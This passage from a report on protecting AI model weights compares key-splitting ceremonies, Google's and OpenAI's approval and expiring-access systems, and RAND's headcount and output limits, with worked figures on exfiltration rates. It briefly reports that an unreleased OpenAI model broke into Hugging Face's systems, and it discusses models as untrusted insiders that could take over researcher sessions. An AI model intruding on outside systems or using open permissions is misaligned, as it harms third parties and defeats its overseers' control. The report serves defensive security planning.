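
where *s* is the secret, the *a*'s are random, and *p* is a prime larger than both the number of custodians and any possible secret.

The scheme does not specify who gets the shares, and staff turnover can undermine it. WithPCI's *Split knowledge and dual control for manual key management operations* warns that in a two-of-three scheme, a custodian who gives up one share must never receive a different one, because they may have kept or memorized the old one. The rules for PINs are looser in one respect. According to SECURITM's *PIN Security Requirements*, they let one person have access to two of the three shares needed to form a key. That person would need only one accomplice, so the key would in effect have two-person protection.

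### The root DNS key ceremony

The best-known group of key custodians helps secure the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names such as example.com into numerical addresses. An extension called DNSSEC adds digital signatures so that computers can detect forged answers. These signatures form chains that lead up to a single root key, and a thief who obtained it could forge the first link in every chain.

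ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates the DNS, keeps this key in hardware security modules in El Segundo, California, and Culpeper, Virginia. Under the design it adopted in 2010, each site has seven crypto officers, volunteers from outside ICANN, and at least three must take part to activate the key. Seven other people hold shares, and any five of them together can unlock an encrypted backup.

The smart cards that activate the module stay in safe-deposit boxes at the site. Each officer has a metal key to one of the boxes, so a burglar who robbed an officer would get only the key.

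ICANN normally holds a ceremony every three months. Only named people may take part, and they pass through doors with fingerprint and retinal scanners, as Vumetric's *DNSSEC Keysigning Ceremony Postponed Because of Locked Safe* (2020) describes. Staff open the safes, and the officers open their boxes and hand over the cards. The module then signs the working keys for the coming months without revealing its own private key. Afterwards the participants seal the pieces and return them to the safes. The organizer follows a public script, a witness records the time of each step, and ICANN films and livestreams the ceremony. Outsiders can therefore check what took place, which is rarely possible with a company's internal approvals.

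On 11 February 2020, the day before a ceremony in El Segundo, routine maintenance revealed a faulty lock mechanism, according to *Root Key Signing Key ceremony postponed* (2020) by IANA, the part of ICANN that manages the root. IANA's head, Davies, explained in *Rescheduling Root KSK Ceremony 40* (2020) that the fault had cut off access to one of the safes. Workers spent more than a day opening it and then replaced the lock. The ceremony was due to start about three days late, according to Davies's *Root KSK Ceremony 40 scheduled for 0000 UTC* (2020). Internet users noticed nothing because ICANN normally signs keys a quarter in advance. Having seven officers did not help, because all seven depended on the same safe.

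The pandemic created a harder problem two months later by keeping the officers from traveling. Without a ceremony, DNSSEC checks would have started failing in July, Domain Incite (2020) reported. ICANN considered drilling open three deposit boxes, according to The Register (2020). Instead, four officers sent in their metal keys and staff acted in their place, according to Digital Watch's *ICANN announced modified DNS root zone key-signing key ceremony* (2020). The staff signed nine months of keys instead of three to delay the next ceremony.

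The ceremony still had the required number of credentials, but employees of ICANN and its affiliate now controlled all of them. The outside volunteers' role was to prevent ICANN from using the key by itself, and for one day that protection depended mainly on the public script and the live video.

### Choosing k and n

A higher *k* makes collusion harder, because a thief has to recruit more people, but it also makes it harder to keep working when custodians are ill, traveling or dead. Suppose each of seven custodians has a 20 percent chance of being unavailable on any given day and a 1 percent chance of being dishonest. If these chances are independent, the choice of *k* has the following effects.

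| Custodians needed, out of seven | Chance that too few are available | Chance that enough are dishonest to steal the key |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.04% | 1 in 490 |
| 3 | 0.5% | 1 in 29,000 |
| 5 | 15% | 1 in 480 million |
| 7 | 79% | 1 in 100 trillion |

The very small numbers in the last column are unreliable because custodians can conspire or be deceived by the same lie, as nuclear crews can. Absences are not independent either, as the pandemic showed. The table may still explain why ICANN asks for three officers at a routine ceremony but five people to recover the backup. ICANN needs the ceremony four times a year but may never need the backup, so it can tolerate a longer search for the custodians to recover it.

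Adding custodians without raising *k* improves availability but also makes it more likely that *k* of them are dishonest. If ICANN doubled the number of officers from seven to fourteen and still needed only three, the chance of three being dishonest would rise about tenfold on the same assumptions.

A high *k* also lets a small group of custodians block recovery of the secret. In a five-of-seven scheme, three custodians who refuse to cooperate or lose their shares can make the secret unrecoverable. If that secret is the key to an encrypted backup of model weights, the developer could lose the model in the disaster the backup was meant to protect against.

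### What a split key can do for weights

Splitting a key would suit that backup. Larkfield, the invented developer, could encrypt a spare copy of its best model, give shares of the decryption key to seven employees in different offices, and require three of them to restore the copy. Neither a thief who stole the drives nor a disloyal custodian acting alone could decrypt the model. Larkfield would open the backup only after a disaster, so it could wait a day for the third person.

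The copies that serve customers need a different arrangement, because a model cannot run until its weights are decrypted. Larkfield's servers restart at all hours, and Larkfield cannot summon three custodians each time, so software has to release the key automatically. A thief who controls that software can get the key without the custodians, and one who can run code where the weights are decrypted does not need the key.

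The root DNS key does not have this problem because a small module can do all the work that requires the key and output only signatures. Such a module lacks the storage for terabytes of weights and the computing power to run a large model.

Card processors face a version of the same problem when they decrypt card data in ordinary software. The PCI Security Standards Council requires them to use keys that expire, for example after 1,024 transactions or 24 hours, whichever comes first, and to erase each key from memory when it expires. A thief who steals a key can therefore read only a limited batch of card data. Nothing similar works for weights, because even changing the encryption key every hour would not affect a stolen copy of the decrypted files.

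However, Larkfield could use split keys to protect the software that releases the decryption key. It could configure its servers to run a new version only after three of seven custodians had signed it. Engineers change that software far less often than servers restart, so the custodians would have time to read each change before signing.

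## Google and OpenAI: approvals, expiring permissions and emergency access

A company can gather custodians for a few rare decisions, but not every time an engineer restarts a server or a researcher opens a checkpoint. For routine work, large technology companies write the approval rules into the software that controls access. Google has published in detail how it does this for the machines that run its services, although it did not design the rules specifically for model weights. OpenAI has published a shorter account of a system that covers weights.

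### Replacing the open shell

Engineers have traditionally managed servers through a shell, a text window that runs whatever commands they type. Someone who opens a shell to restart one program may also be able to read data, copy files or shut down the machine.

Google worried about accidents as well as malice. *Zero Touch Prod*, by two Google engineers (Czapiński and Wolafka, 2019), described how an engineer could cause an outage by mistyping the name of a group of machines, pasting the wrong command or typing in the wrong window. The risk grows with the number of engineers. The paper estimated that one service takes a team of about 14 to keep running, so a hundred services take 1,400. If each engineer has a 0.1 percent chance of making a mistake that leads to a major outage, the chance of at least one such outage is less than 1.4 percent for one team but more than 75 percent for all 1,400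 engineers.

Under Google's Zero Touch Prod program, every change to a live service must be made by automation, pass a software check beforehand, or go through an emergency route that leaves a record. Google staff explained the reasoning in *Building Secure and Reliable Systems* (Adkins, Beyer and colleagues, 2020). Its chapter *Design for Least Privilege* (Barrett, Joyner and colleagues) uses the example of a program that sends new settings to a company's web servers. If the program connects through a shell, anyone who takes it over can stop the servers, replace their software or read their data. If it connects through an interface that accepts only a settings file, an intruder could still send harmful settings but could do nothing else through it.

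A narrow interface also produces better logs. Each entry can show which settings file the program sent, whereas shell logs may show only that someone opened a session. Even a full transcript of a shell session can be hard to interpret, and an insider who knows the system can easily evade many session-recording tools.

When engineers need more flexibility, Google puts a proxy between them and the servers. To stop a running program, for example, an engineer types the usual command with a prefix that sends it to the proxy. The proxy logs the command, checks that she belongs to a group allowed to use that tool, and waits for someone in a second group to approve. It then runs the command and returns the result. Except in emergencies, the servers reject administrative commands that come from anywhere else.

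The proxy can also limit how fast changes take effect, so that one mistaken command does not restart every server at once. Google acknowledges that proxies cost money to maintain, can fail and cut everyone off, and depend on access policies that may contain errors.

Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) apply the same idea to weights in Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. They want to limit how many people can access weights without anyone else's agreement. They argue that this requires interfaces that let researchers do standard machine-learning work and that the company can then harden against attack. Such interfaces would suit routine training and testing better than interpretability research. Shah and colleagues also recommend treating the AI system itself as an untrusted insider and controlling its access.

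Google estimates that Zero Touch Prod could have prevented or reduced about 13 percent of the outages it evaluated. Czapiński and Wolafka write that staff set criteria for which outages counted, applied them to a sample of post-outage reports, and extrapolated to the rest. They also report that the savings would be well above the cost of adopting the program, but give no dollar figure. People working on the program made the estimate, and it does not cover how many thefts the program would prevent.

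### Permissions that expire

At Google, the right to manage a service belongs to a "production role." Anyone in the role can read, change or delete the service's data and run programs with its authority. In a June 2024 description of its controls, Google said it replaces permanent membership in these roles with eligibility. An eligible engineer must request access, give a business reason and get another authorized person's approval before joining the role temporarily, typically for less than a day. Google calls this form of just-in-time access "access on demand."

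For sufficiently sensitive services, the reason must refer to an ongoing emergency. Google calls these grants "exceedingly rare" for its most sensitive roles and audits each one afterwards, but it does not publish a count. Google also says some services may take longer to adopt the latest controls, so the strictest rules may not apply everywhere.

Expiring permissions would achieve little if an engineer could write a program to fetch the data and run it under the service's identity. Google therefore checks that programs come from code that a second person has reviewed. Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg* gives the aim as preventing employees who act alone from reaching user data directly or indirectly. (Borg is the system that assigns programs to Google's machines.)

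Google concedes that this check can slow down new projects and experiments that involve no sensitive data, so some programs always run without it. Google keeps those programs off the machines that run its sensitive services. This compromise is harder for an AI developer, because researchers constantly change their experimental code and often need to run it on the company's most sensitive files. Reviewing every small change slows down research, but without any review a researcher can write a program that copies the weights.

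### OpenAI's access service

OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) describes AccessManager, a service that handles staff requests for permissions. Each resource has a policy stating who can approve access to it, and AccessManager sends requests to those people. Access to storage that contains model weights requires multi-party approval. For sensitive resources, permission ends after a set period unless someone renews it. OpenAI did not publish the length of that period, the number of approvers or the number of people with access. These details matter because staff who automatically renewed a 90-day permission, for example, would in practice have standing access.

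OpenAI also connected GPT-4 to AccessManager. When an employee searches for a resource, the model suggests roles that would grant access to it. This helps employees who would otherwise request a broad role because they can't find the narrow one, a common cause of excessive permissions. The model may suggest the wrong role, so the employee checks the suggestion when making the request, and approvers check it again if the policy requires approval.

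Some of OpenAI's controls do not depend on an approver's judgment. For example, its research network blocks outgoing traffic except to listed destinations, so a researcher with permission to read a checkpoint cannot simply send it to a personal account. Changes to the code that sets up the infrastructure do need multi-party approval before they take effect. OpenAI allows exceptions for research, with other controls to compensate.

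OpenAI published a newer description of its controls, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, on 28 May 2026 to show how it meets legal requirements in California and the European Union (OpenAI, 2026). The framework lists encryption, multi-factor authentication, multi-party approval and detailed logging for unreleased weights. Only authorized staff may use interfaces to the weights, at a limited rate, and OpenAI regularly reviews their access. It also screens employees and contractors. The list does not mention AccessManager or expiring permissions. OpenAI calls the list non-exhaustive, so it may well still use both, but the framework does not commit it to doing so.

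That summer an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes the response. The company paused some work in its research clusters, isolated risky programs more strictly, removed shared services that might be vulnerable and reduced standing privileges. It wrote that the stronger security had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research." OpenAI did not specify whether the standing privileges belonged to people or to software, but some still existed two years after it described AccessManager.

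OpenAI was also rewriting its main safety document, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The existing version, the *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, requires safeguards during development as well as before release for models that reach its "Critical" capability level. An early critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, expressed a wish for stronger principles, such as making it very hard even for staff to download the weights. In November, OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, about containing and monitoring its models. These later documents are mostly about what models might do. That problem overlaps with staff access, because a model that takes over a researcher's session can use whatever permissions are open at the time.

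Google DeepMind's main public commitments are in its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), whose current version, 3.1, dates from 17 April. The framework defines capability levels at which a model could pose a higher risk of severe harm without extra protections. Google DeepMind (2025) stated that it also applies security measures before a model reaches those levels. A commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed the new version's heightened security standard, Security Level 2+, but objected that the framework still relies on the company's own judgment, with limited accountability to outsiders.

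### A checkpoint for four hours

Larkfield, the invented developer, might combine Google's and OpenAI's methods to handle a request like this one. A researcher wants to know why a model became worse at arithmetic halfway through training. Chat access is not enough because she needs to run her own code on one checkpoint for four hours.

At nine in the morning she searches the company's access service for the checkpoint and finds a permission to read only that checkpoint, from one isolated machine. She could have asked for a role covering all of the project's storage, but the narrower permission is enough.

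She enters her experiment's ticket number. Google asks for such references because software can check them much more easily than a sentence like "needed for debugging." Larkfield's service confirms that the ticket is open, belongs to her and lists this checkpoint.

The service then shows the request on her phone and asks her to confirm it. Barrett and colleagues describe this step as a defense against an attacker who has broken into many company computers, perhaps including the approver's. Staff often use the same kind of centrally managed computer, so a method that works on one may work on them all, but an attacker would probably need a different method for a hardened phone. The step does not stop a dishonest researcher, who would confirm her own request.

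Next, a colleague who understands her work sees the checkpoint, the machine, the ticket and the proposed end time. He asks why she can't use a smaller test model. She answers that the problem appears only in the large one, and he approves.

Her four hours begin at 9:20. The machine can connect only to a short list of addresses, and a proxy records her commands. At 1:20 her permission to read the storage ends, but her program has already loaded the checkpoint into memory and may have saved a copy on the machine's disk, so Larkfield's service must also stop the program and wipe the machine. A company could easily overlook this step, because the log would show an expired permission even if the service skipped it.

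With standing access, her account could have reached the checkpoint during all 8,760 hours of the year. A single grant reduces that to four hours, about 0.05 percent of the year, though the benefit shrinks if she requests access often.

| Four-hour grants per year | Hours of access | Share of the year | Chance that an intruder with her account for 30 days sees a new grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.05% | 8% |
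| 12 | 48 | 0.5% | 63% |
| 52 | 208 | 2.4% | 99% |
| 250 | 1,000 | 11% | Nearly 100% |
| Standing access | 8,760 | 100% | No grant needed |

The last column assumes that grants begin at random times. If she makes *n* requests a year, the chance is

1 − *e*^(−30*n*/365)

If a researcher requests access once a month, her hours of access fall by more than 99 percent, but an intruder who can wait 30 days will probably still see access granted. A dishonest researcher doesn't have to wait, because she can invent a plausible experiment and request access for it.

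Four hours may also be enough time to steal most of a model. Over a one-gigabit connection, a thief could copy about 1.8 of Larkfield's two terabytes in that time and take the rest during the next grant. If the network limited outgoing data to one megabyte per second, the thief could copy only 14.4 gigabytes in four hours and would need 139 grants to take the whole model. Even if the thief first quantized the files to a quarter of their size, copying them would still take 35 grants. Short permissions and limits on outgoing data therefore protect weights far better together than separately.

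### Emergency access at Google

A faulty update could make Google's access software refuse every request, including those from the engineers trying to repair it. Barrett and colleagues recommend a break-glass route for such failures, generally available only to the engineers responsible for keeping the service running. If the system that checks users and devices fails, they would allow the route to be used only from "panic rooms," which have extra physical security. They also recommend monitoring every use closely and testing the route regularly, since a company might otherwise discover during an emergency that the route doesn't work.

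Emergency access does not have to remove every control. Czapiński and Wolafka describe a different remedy for each type of failure. If the approval service is down, an engineer contacts the team that runs it, or asks to act alone and gives a reason. A request to act alone should probably alert security staff. If the proxy cannot reach the central log, its operators can let it keep records locally. If the proxy itself is down, the engineer asks for temporary membership in the group that can reach the service directly.

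Google's later rules are stricter. They require another person's approval even for emergency access to the services the company's security depends on, such as those that check identities. The one exception is when Google has locked itself out. Google keeps the keys for this offline on tamper-resistant hardware and logs a complete transcript whenever someone uses them.

Google's staff can also get emergency access to cloud customers' data, including any weights that an AI developer stores on machines it rents from Google. Google explained in February 2025 that customers can sign up to approve or refuse its staff's access to certain data. During an outage, however, engineers can reach the data without the customer's approval. Google's tools record the access and the reason for it, and its security team audits it. Customers can also see the log for supported services. A developer can keep its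 encryption keys outside Google, so that Google's staff cannot decrypt stored weights without the developer's permission, but this alone does not protect weights while a model is running.

After an engineer uses emergency access, Google usually has the engineer's own team review what happened. Teammates know the work and can notice when a colleague repeatedly uses emergency access to reach something they don't need. A central security team looks for patterns across the company, since an attacker may do only one or two odd things in each team. Google also treats repeated emergency use as a sign that an ordinary tool is missing. If engineers use emergency access every week to restart the same program, someone should build a safe command for restarting it.

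### What hospital logs show

Barrett and colleagues warn that emergency access can become routine without a strong culture of auditing. This happened in a group of Norwegian hospitals. Hospital software often lets staff override a refusal of access by giving a reason, because a doctor who cannot open an unconscious patient's record may miss a dangerous allergy. The software logs the override for later review.

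*A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems Based on Audit Trails from Access Logs* (Røstad and Edsberg, 2006) examined a system of this kind in central Norway. In one month, staff used the exception route to open the records of 54 percent of the roughly 99,000 patients in the logs. About 43 percent of the system's roughly 12,000 users did so at least once, creating around 295,000 log entries. Røstad and Edsberg concluded that such use was too frequent and widespread to count as exceptional. They also found that the log was impractical to audit for misuse because it was so large and many of the stated reasons were uninformative or came from a preset list.

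At one minute per entry, reviewing the month's 295,000 log entries would take about 4,900 hours, or the full-time work of roughly 30 people. Most of that time would be spent reading about ordinary care. If ten entries recorded staff looking up neighbors or celebrities, a reviewer would read 29,500 entries on average for each improper lookup, and an entry containing only the word "treatment" would give little clue whether the lookup was proper.

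An emergency alert is useful only when legitimate emergencies are rare. If *L* legitimate uses and *A* abuses occur in a month, the share of alerts that point to abuse is

*A* / (*A* + *L*)

Suppose one use of emergency access is an abuse. An investigator who opens a single alert at random has a one-in-three chance of finding it if the only other alerts are two real emergencies, but a one-in-a-thousand chance if there are 999 routine uses. The abuser also attracts less suspicion when colleagues use emergency access every day without being asked why.

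Norwegian hospital staff used the exception route because the ordinary one did not fit their work, so the figures do not show that they were dishonest. Patients move between wards, specialists advise on one another's cases, and permissions based on job titles can't cover all of this. An AI developer could create the same problem by setting permissions too narrowly or taking too long to approve requests. It would see far fewer exceptions, though, since perhaps dozens of people need to read its weights, while thousands of hospital staff need to read patient records. If a developer had even a few emergency reads of its weights each month, it should find out which of its normal procedures was failing.

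Hospitals also have a stronger case than AI developers do for letting staff act first and explain later, because a delay can kill a patient, while a delay in reading weight files usually means losing money or research time. RAND would allow no emergency access to weights at its top security level.

In 2026, OpenAI adopted a rule for monitoring its models that could also help with alerts about people. When the monitoring system raises its highest-priority alert, the safety, security and research teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If Larkfield applied this rule to emergency access, a session that nobody could explain would end after half an hour. A thief could still copy a lot of data in that time unless the network was slow.

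### Approving by habit

Approvers can also stop paying attention. Suppose a Larkfield approver handles 20 requests each working day, or about 5,000 a year, and one request in 10,000 is malicious. She will see a malicious request about once every two years. Until then, any refusal will delay an honest colleague and quick approvals will seem correct, so she may gradually stop reading the details without deciding to.

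Approvers may also find it awkward to refuse a manager, a senior colleague, or someone standing at their desk waiting for an answer. Barrett and colleagues consider multi-party authorization of little value unless approvers can refuse. They suggest letting approvers refer a request to a security team afterwards instead of confronting the requester. They also suggest independently auditing some or all approvals of a given type.

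Audits of this kind work better against repeated misuse than against a single theft. If auditors check a random 5 percent of approvals, they have a 5 percent chance of examining any one malicious request and about a 40 percent chance of examining at least one out of ten. A thief needs to copy the weights only once, so Larkfield should save random audits for less dangerous requests.

In *Access Service*, the software company Segment argued that a central team of approvers often knows too little about each request and may grant more access than the person needs. Segment instead had colleagues review requests for temporary access. A close colleague understands the work better, but may approve a request out of friendship or because he expects the same favor in return. Larkfield already requires one of the two approvers for copying weights to come from security, and it could draw the other from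 the researcher's team.

The most practical remedy is to require fewer approvals. Google's proxies run safe commands, such as listing how much computing power a program uses, without anyone's approval. Larkfield could likewise let researchers run standard tests on a checkpoint through an interface that returns only scores. If this cut the approver's load from 20 requests a day to two, she could spend ten minutes on each and finish in 20 minutes. Spending two minutes on each of the original 20 would take 40 minutes.

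Larkfield could test whether its approvers read requests by occasionally sending fake ones that list an unapproved destination or a ticket for a different model. The system would have to block these requests even if someone approved them. If approvers passed half of the fakes, the second approval would be much weaker than the company's policy implied, and Larkfield could then find out whether the approvers were too busy, poorly informed or afraid to refuse.

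## RAND's numerical limits on who may touch weights

Google and OpenAI have published descriptions of how their staff get access to weights, but these don't include how many people have it. RAND proposed numerical limits in its 2024 study of how to protect weights. At its third security level (SL3) and above, at most 100 people may run their own code on the weights through a connection that limits how much data comes out, at most 50 may work with the weights freely on an isolated network, and at most 20 may make copies.

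### Where the numbers come from

RAND relied mainly on interviews with 32 experts, though the study's conclusion gives the number as 31. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, and four were independent experts who had worked at such companies. The others were six government specialists in national security, six prominent figures from the security industry and two experts on insider threats.

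RAND sorted attackers into five classes by the people, time and money they could spend on one operation. It listed 38 ways to steal weights and asked experts how likely each class was to succeed at each one. It generally assigned a protective measure to the lowest security level whose attackers could carry out the attack it guards against. RAND revised the levels over several rounds of consultation and looked for compromises where the experts disagreed.

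The study contains no calculation for the limits of 100, 50 and 20, so they are probably round numbers that reflect informed judgment. RAND offers its levels as a guide for security teams, not a compliance standard. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND follow-up, applies the same five levels to research know-how and describes its framework as descriptive. The framework estimates what it would take to keep out a given attacker, and each developer has to decide which attackers it needs to keep out.

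### How access narrows from SL1 to SL5

Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Main rules on staff access |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | One amateur with several days and up to $1,000 | Relevant groups of employees have access, and the system logs it |
| SL2 | One skilled professional with several weeks and up to $10,000 | The whole relevant development team may have access, but only on servers |
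| SL3 | Ten experienced professionals with several months and up to $1 million, or an insider | Limits of 100, 50 and 20 people; two approvers for sensitive code |
| SL4 | A hundred specialists with a year and up to $10 million | A 24-hour wait on code changes; reliability screening |
| SL5 | A thousand specialists with years and up to $1 billion | Nobody works alone; nobody can recover a lost key |

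At SL1, a developer mostly trusts its employees to keep sensitive files on company machines. At SL2, it keeps the weights off laptops. Staff must confirm their identity with a hardware security key for every sensitive action, or at least whenever a short period, such as 60 seconds, has passed since the last confirmation. Researchers may still copy the weights to another server for their own work, as long as the copy has the same protections.

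SL2 does not cover insiders, although RAND considers them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. A developer could therefore meet SL2, keep out most criminals, and still have several hundred engineers who could each take the model.

SL3 is the first level meant to stop insiders. The developer stores the weights in a few centrally managed places, and researchers can no longer make extra copies just for convenience.

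### The rules at SL3

The three headcount limits cover the more flexible kinds of access and exclude employees who only send prompts to the model. RAND does not specify whether the groups may overlap, so the total could range from 100 to 170 people. It also does not limit how many people may edit the code that guards the weights, and relies on approvals and reviews instead.

Nobody may have standing access. Permissions must be renewed periodically, but RAND does not say how often. No outside service may have access to the weights.

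At least two people must approve any update to sensitive code. RAND considers it critical that nobody can bypass this rule, for instance with a "force submit" command or by editing the files directly. Security staff must also review other sensitive actions before they run, which RAND concedes may cause a significant delay.

The 20 people who can copy the weights need approval from several people, including a senior executive such as the chief information security officer, before making a full copy. The approval covers a fixed number of copies, all of which must stay inside the access-control system. If Larkfield, the invented developer, opens two data centers, its executives might approve two copies. An engineer who then wants a third for testing would need new approval.

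RAND also calls for background checks on all employees and extensive screening every six months for those who can access weights or other sensitive systems. By comparison, the nuclear program reinvestigates personnel only every five years.

### Stricter rules at SL4 and SL5

At SL4, changes to the code that controls access to the weights must wait at least 24 hours between proposal and approval. Without this delay, an attacker who controls two engineers' laptops could propose a malicious change from one overnight and immediately approve it from the other. With it, the engineers and their colleagues would probably see the change during the next working day and could block it. The timer on a Minuteman launch command similarly gives other crews time to cancel.

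SL4 must also prevent one person or a pair from physically reaching the machines without further approval or validation, so two conspirators who could defeat an ordinary two-person rule would still need to get past somebody else. Guards and electronic systems must watch every route in, and nobody may bring a phone or laptop near the machines.

RAND recommends screening comparable to the military's Personnel Reliability Program for people with direct access, and occasional integrity tests for employees. It acknowledges that nobody knows how well such tests predict behavior, but reports that at least some kinds have deterred misconduct.

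At SL5, nobody may interact with the system without other trusted, authorized people present. This is a true two-person rule, unlike the approvals at SL3.

SL5 also forbids any way of recovering a lost key. At most companies, a help desk or administrator can restore access for an employee who loses a password, and an attacker can deceive or bribe that person. Banning recovery removes that risk, but losing a key means permanently losing the data it protects, so a developer would presumably need several copies of its weights under separate keys. SL5 also puts security ahead of availability by banning emergency access, even when customers have no service.

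In 2024 RAND judged that no developer could yet reach SL5, and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies. A draft SL5 Standard published in 2026 describes the requirements in more detail.

Research know-how is harder to control than weights, since a person can pass on a valuable technique in a short conversation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues still recommend some of the same controls for it. They call for just-in-time access to special privileges at level 3, and for two people or a team to be involved in access to the most sensitive know-how at level 4. Level 4 also includes mandatory vacations and job rotation, which banks use for similar reasons. A developer may reasonably choose a higher level for its weights than for its know-how.

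### Three ways to use weights without taking them

RAND's limits would be hard to meet if everyone who needed the weights had to be able to read the files. Sella Nevo, the study's lead author, told Rodriguez and Harris (2024, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*) that hundreds of people had access to the weights even at the companies he thought took security most seriously. He accepted that many of them needed it for their work.

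His answer was to give most of them narrower access, like the access a public chatbot gives its users. At SL3, every way of using the weights must make them hard to copy, and RAND suggests three designs for this.

Staff can run only functions that the security team has checked. For ordinary use, a function might accept text and return text. For training, RAND proposes a pair of functions that pass data forward through the model and pass corrections back, so that trusted researchers can fine-tune the model without being able to read its weights.

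Checking these functions takes skill. A function that returns a single weight by its index looks harmless, but a thief could copy the whole model by calling it once for every weight. Letting researchers write their own loss function, the formula that scores how wrong the model's answers are, is also dangerous because a researcher could use the scores to extract the weights.

With limited output, researchers upload any code they like to a secure server, which runs it on the weights and returns the results slowly. The limit covers every kind of output, because a thief could disguise weights as something else. RAND's example is 400 kilobytes an hour, or about 900 bits a second. RAND estimates that a person can read only about 100 bits a second, so a well-designed limit need not slow down someone reading results on a screen.

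Nevo gave the example of a researcher who wants to see a graph. If the picture takes up 200 kilobytes, it would take almost four and a half hours to arrive at 100 bits a second. If the 100 points plotted on it take up 800 bytes, they would arrive in about a minute, and the researcher's own computer could draw the graph. Someone has to build software that automatically sends the points instead of the picture, or researchers will keep using up their allowance by accident.

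Engineers in an isolated room can work with the weights however they like, but their computers have no outside connections and no storage device may enter or leave. This suits work that has to read large parts of the weights, which may include some interpretability research. RAND found the approach promising but expensive and hard to expand. Its security depends on people being unable to carry much out in their heads or on paper, but a single hidden memory card can hold a terabyte.

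These designs ease the headcount problem because they let more people use the weights without increasing the number who can steal them. But they require a lot of new software. RAND noted that many existing ways of working, including popular tools for debugging and interpretability, give full access to the weights and so fit none of the three designs.

### Why the output limits have to be shared

RAND illustrates limited output with several numbers that do not fit together. It suggests keeping total output below 1 percent of the size of the weights per year. For a one-terabyte model, that is 10 gigabytes. A server limited to 400 kilobytes an hour meets this target:

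400 KB × 24 × 365 ≈ 3.5 GB a year

RAND also suggests giving each approved researcher one gigabyte of output a month, with a hard limit of, for example, 50 accounts:

50 × 1 GB × 12 = 600 GB a year

That is 60 times the 1 percent target and more than half of the model. If all 100 people allowed this kind of access had such a quota, the total would be 1,200 gigabytes, more than the whole model. The quotas are also inconsistent with the hourly limit, since a connection limited to 400 kilobytes an hour can carry only about 0.3 gigabytes a month.

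The monthly quota works against one person acting alone, who would need 83 years to take a terabyte. It is much weaker against an attacker who controls many accounts, especially if the attacker does not need the whole file. RAND advises developers to assume that thieves will keep only four bits of each weight, and warns that for some models, part of the weights, perhaps a quarter, might be enough to provide dangerous capabilities. For a one-terabyte model that stores each weight in 16 bits, the theft times would be as follows.

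| What the thief takes | Size | One account at 1 GB a month | 50 accounts at 1 GB a month each | All accounts sharing 10 GB a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The full weights | 1,000 GB | 83 years | 20 months | 100 years |
| A four-bit copy | 250 GB | 21 years | 5 months | 25 years |
| A quarter of the four-bit copy | 62.5 GB | 5 years | 5 weeks | 6 years |

A shared limit protects the weights much better than individual quotas because adding researchers does not increase the total. A thief who takes over a second account gets only a larger share of the same 10 gigabytes.

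To allow for such shortcuts, RAND recommends setting limits as if the weights were at least ten times smaller. A yearly limit of one percent on a one-terabyte model then becomes one gigabyte for everybody combined. Divided among 100 researchers, this is about 27 kilobytes a day each, or roughly nine pages of plain text. Some researchers could work within that limit, but others would need the isolated room.

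At SL4, RAND extends the limit to every continuous connection out of the protected machines and wants hardware to enforce it, for example with cables that cannot carry more data. It suggests a total of 5 percent of the weights per year but says the right figure needs more research. At SL5, up to 50 gigabytes a month may leave an isolated network by any route, which is again 600 gigabytes a year. Several people must review and approve each transfer, and the storage devices may hold no more than about a hundredth of the weights.

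### What a headcount limit is worth

Even with good interfaces, some people will be able to read or copy the weights. Suppose that each of *N* such people has a probability *p* of being compromised, whether through disloyalty, threats or a stolen account. If these events are independent, the chance that at least one person is compromised is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

If stealing the weights takes two people, what matters is the chance that at least two are compromised. To get it, subtract the chance that exactly one is:

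1 − (1 − *p*)^*N* − *Np*(1 − *p*)^(*N* − 1)

Nobody knows the true value of *p*. The table uses 0.5 percent as an illustration and includes a group of 300 to represent the "hundreds" that Nevo described.

| People with access | At least one compromised | At least two compromised |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 9.5% | 0.5% |
| 50 | 22% | 2.6% |
| 100 | 39% | 9% |
| 300 | 78% | 44% |

Cutting the group from 100 people to 20 makes a theft by one person about four times less likely and a theft that needs two people about twenty times less likely. As long as the risks are small, the first grows roughly in proportion to the number of people in the group, and the second to the square of that number.

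A second approval can also offset the risk of a larger group. According to the table, 100 people who need an accomplice pose about the same risk as 20 who can each act alone. This is a strong argument for requiring a second person to approve copying weights, particularly at a developer that cannot cut its access list any further.

Nevo made a similar calculation with a higher risk per employee. If a chief executive were 98 percent sure of each of 50 employees, the chance that none would leak the weights would be only about 37 percent. He doubted that any chief executive knew 50 employees well enough to be that sure.

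The experts' attack ratings also suggest that 0.5 percent may be too low for a powerful state. They gave the most capable states a better than 80 percent chance of succeeding with bribery in a single operation against an average technology company, and the same for extortion. In a group of 100, an 80 percent chance of compromising at least one person corresponds to a *p* of about 1.6 percent. At that rate, cutting the group to 20 would lower the chance to about 28 percent. This comparison is rough because the ratings assume a company with only basic security and count any bribe that brings the attacker closer to the weights as a success.

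### Testing the assumptions

The calculation assumes that each person is compromised independently, but a single event could compromise many at once, such as an attacker taking over the system that manages everyone's accounts. If such an event has a 1 percent chance of happening, the chance that at least two of 20 people are compromised rises from 0.5 percent to 1.4 percent. Cutting the group to ten would lower it only to 1.1 percent, because most of the remaining risk does not depend on the number of people. A developer with a list that short would do better to protect its account system than to cut the list further.

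A thief may also deceive an honest approver instead of recruiting a dishonest one. If a lone compromised employee had a 30 percent chance of getting a false request approved, the chance of theft under two-person approval would be about 3 percent for 20 people, 8.5 percent for 50 and 18 percent for 100. The second approval would still help, but much less than in the table.

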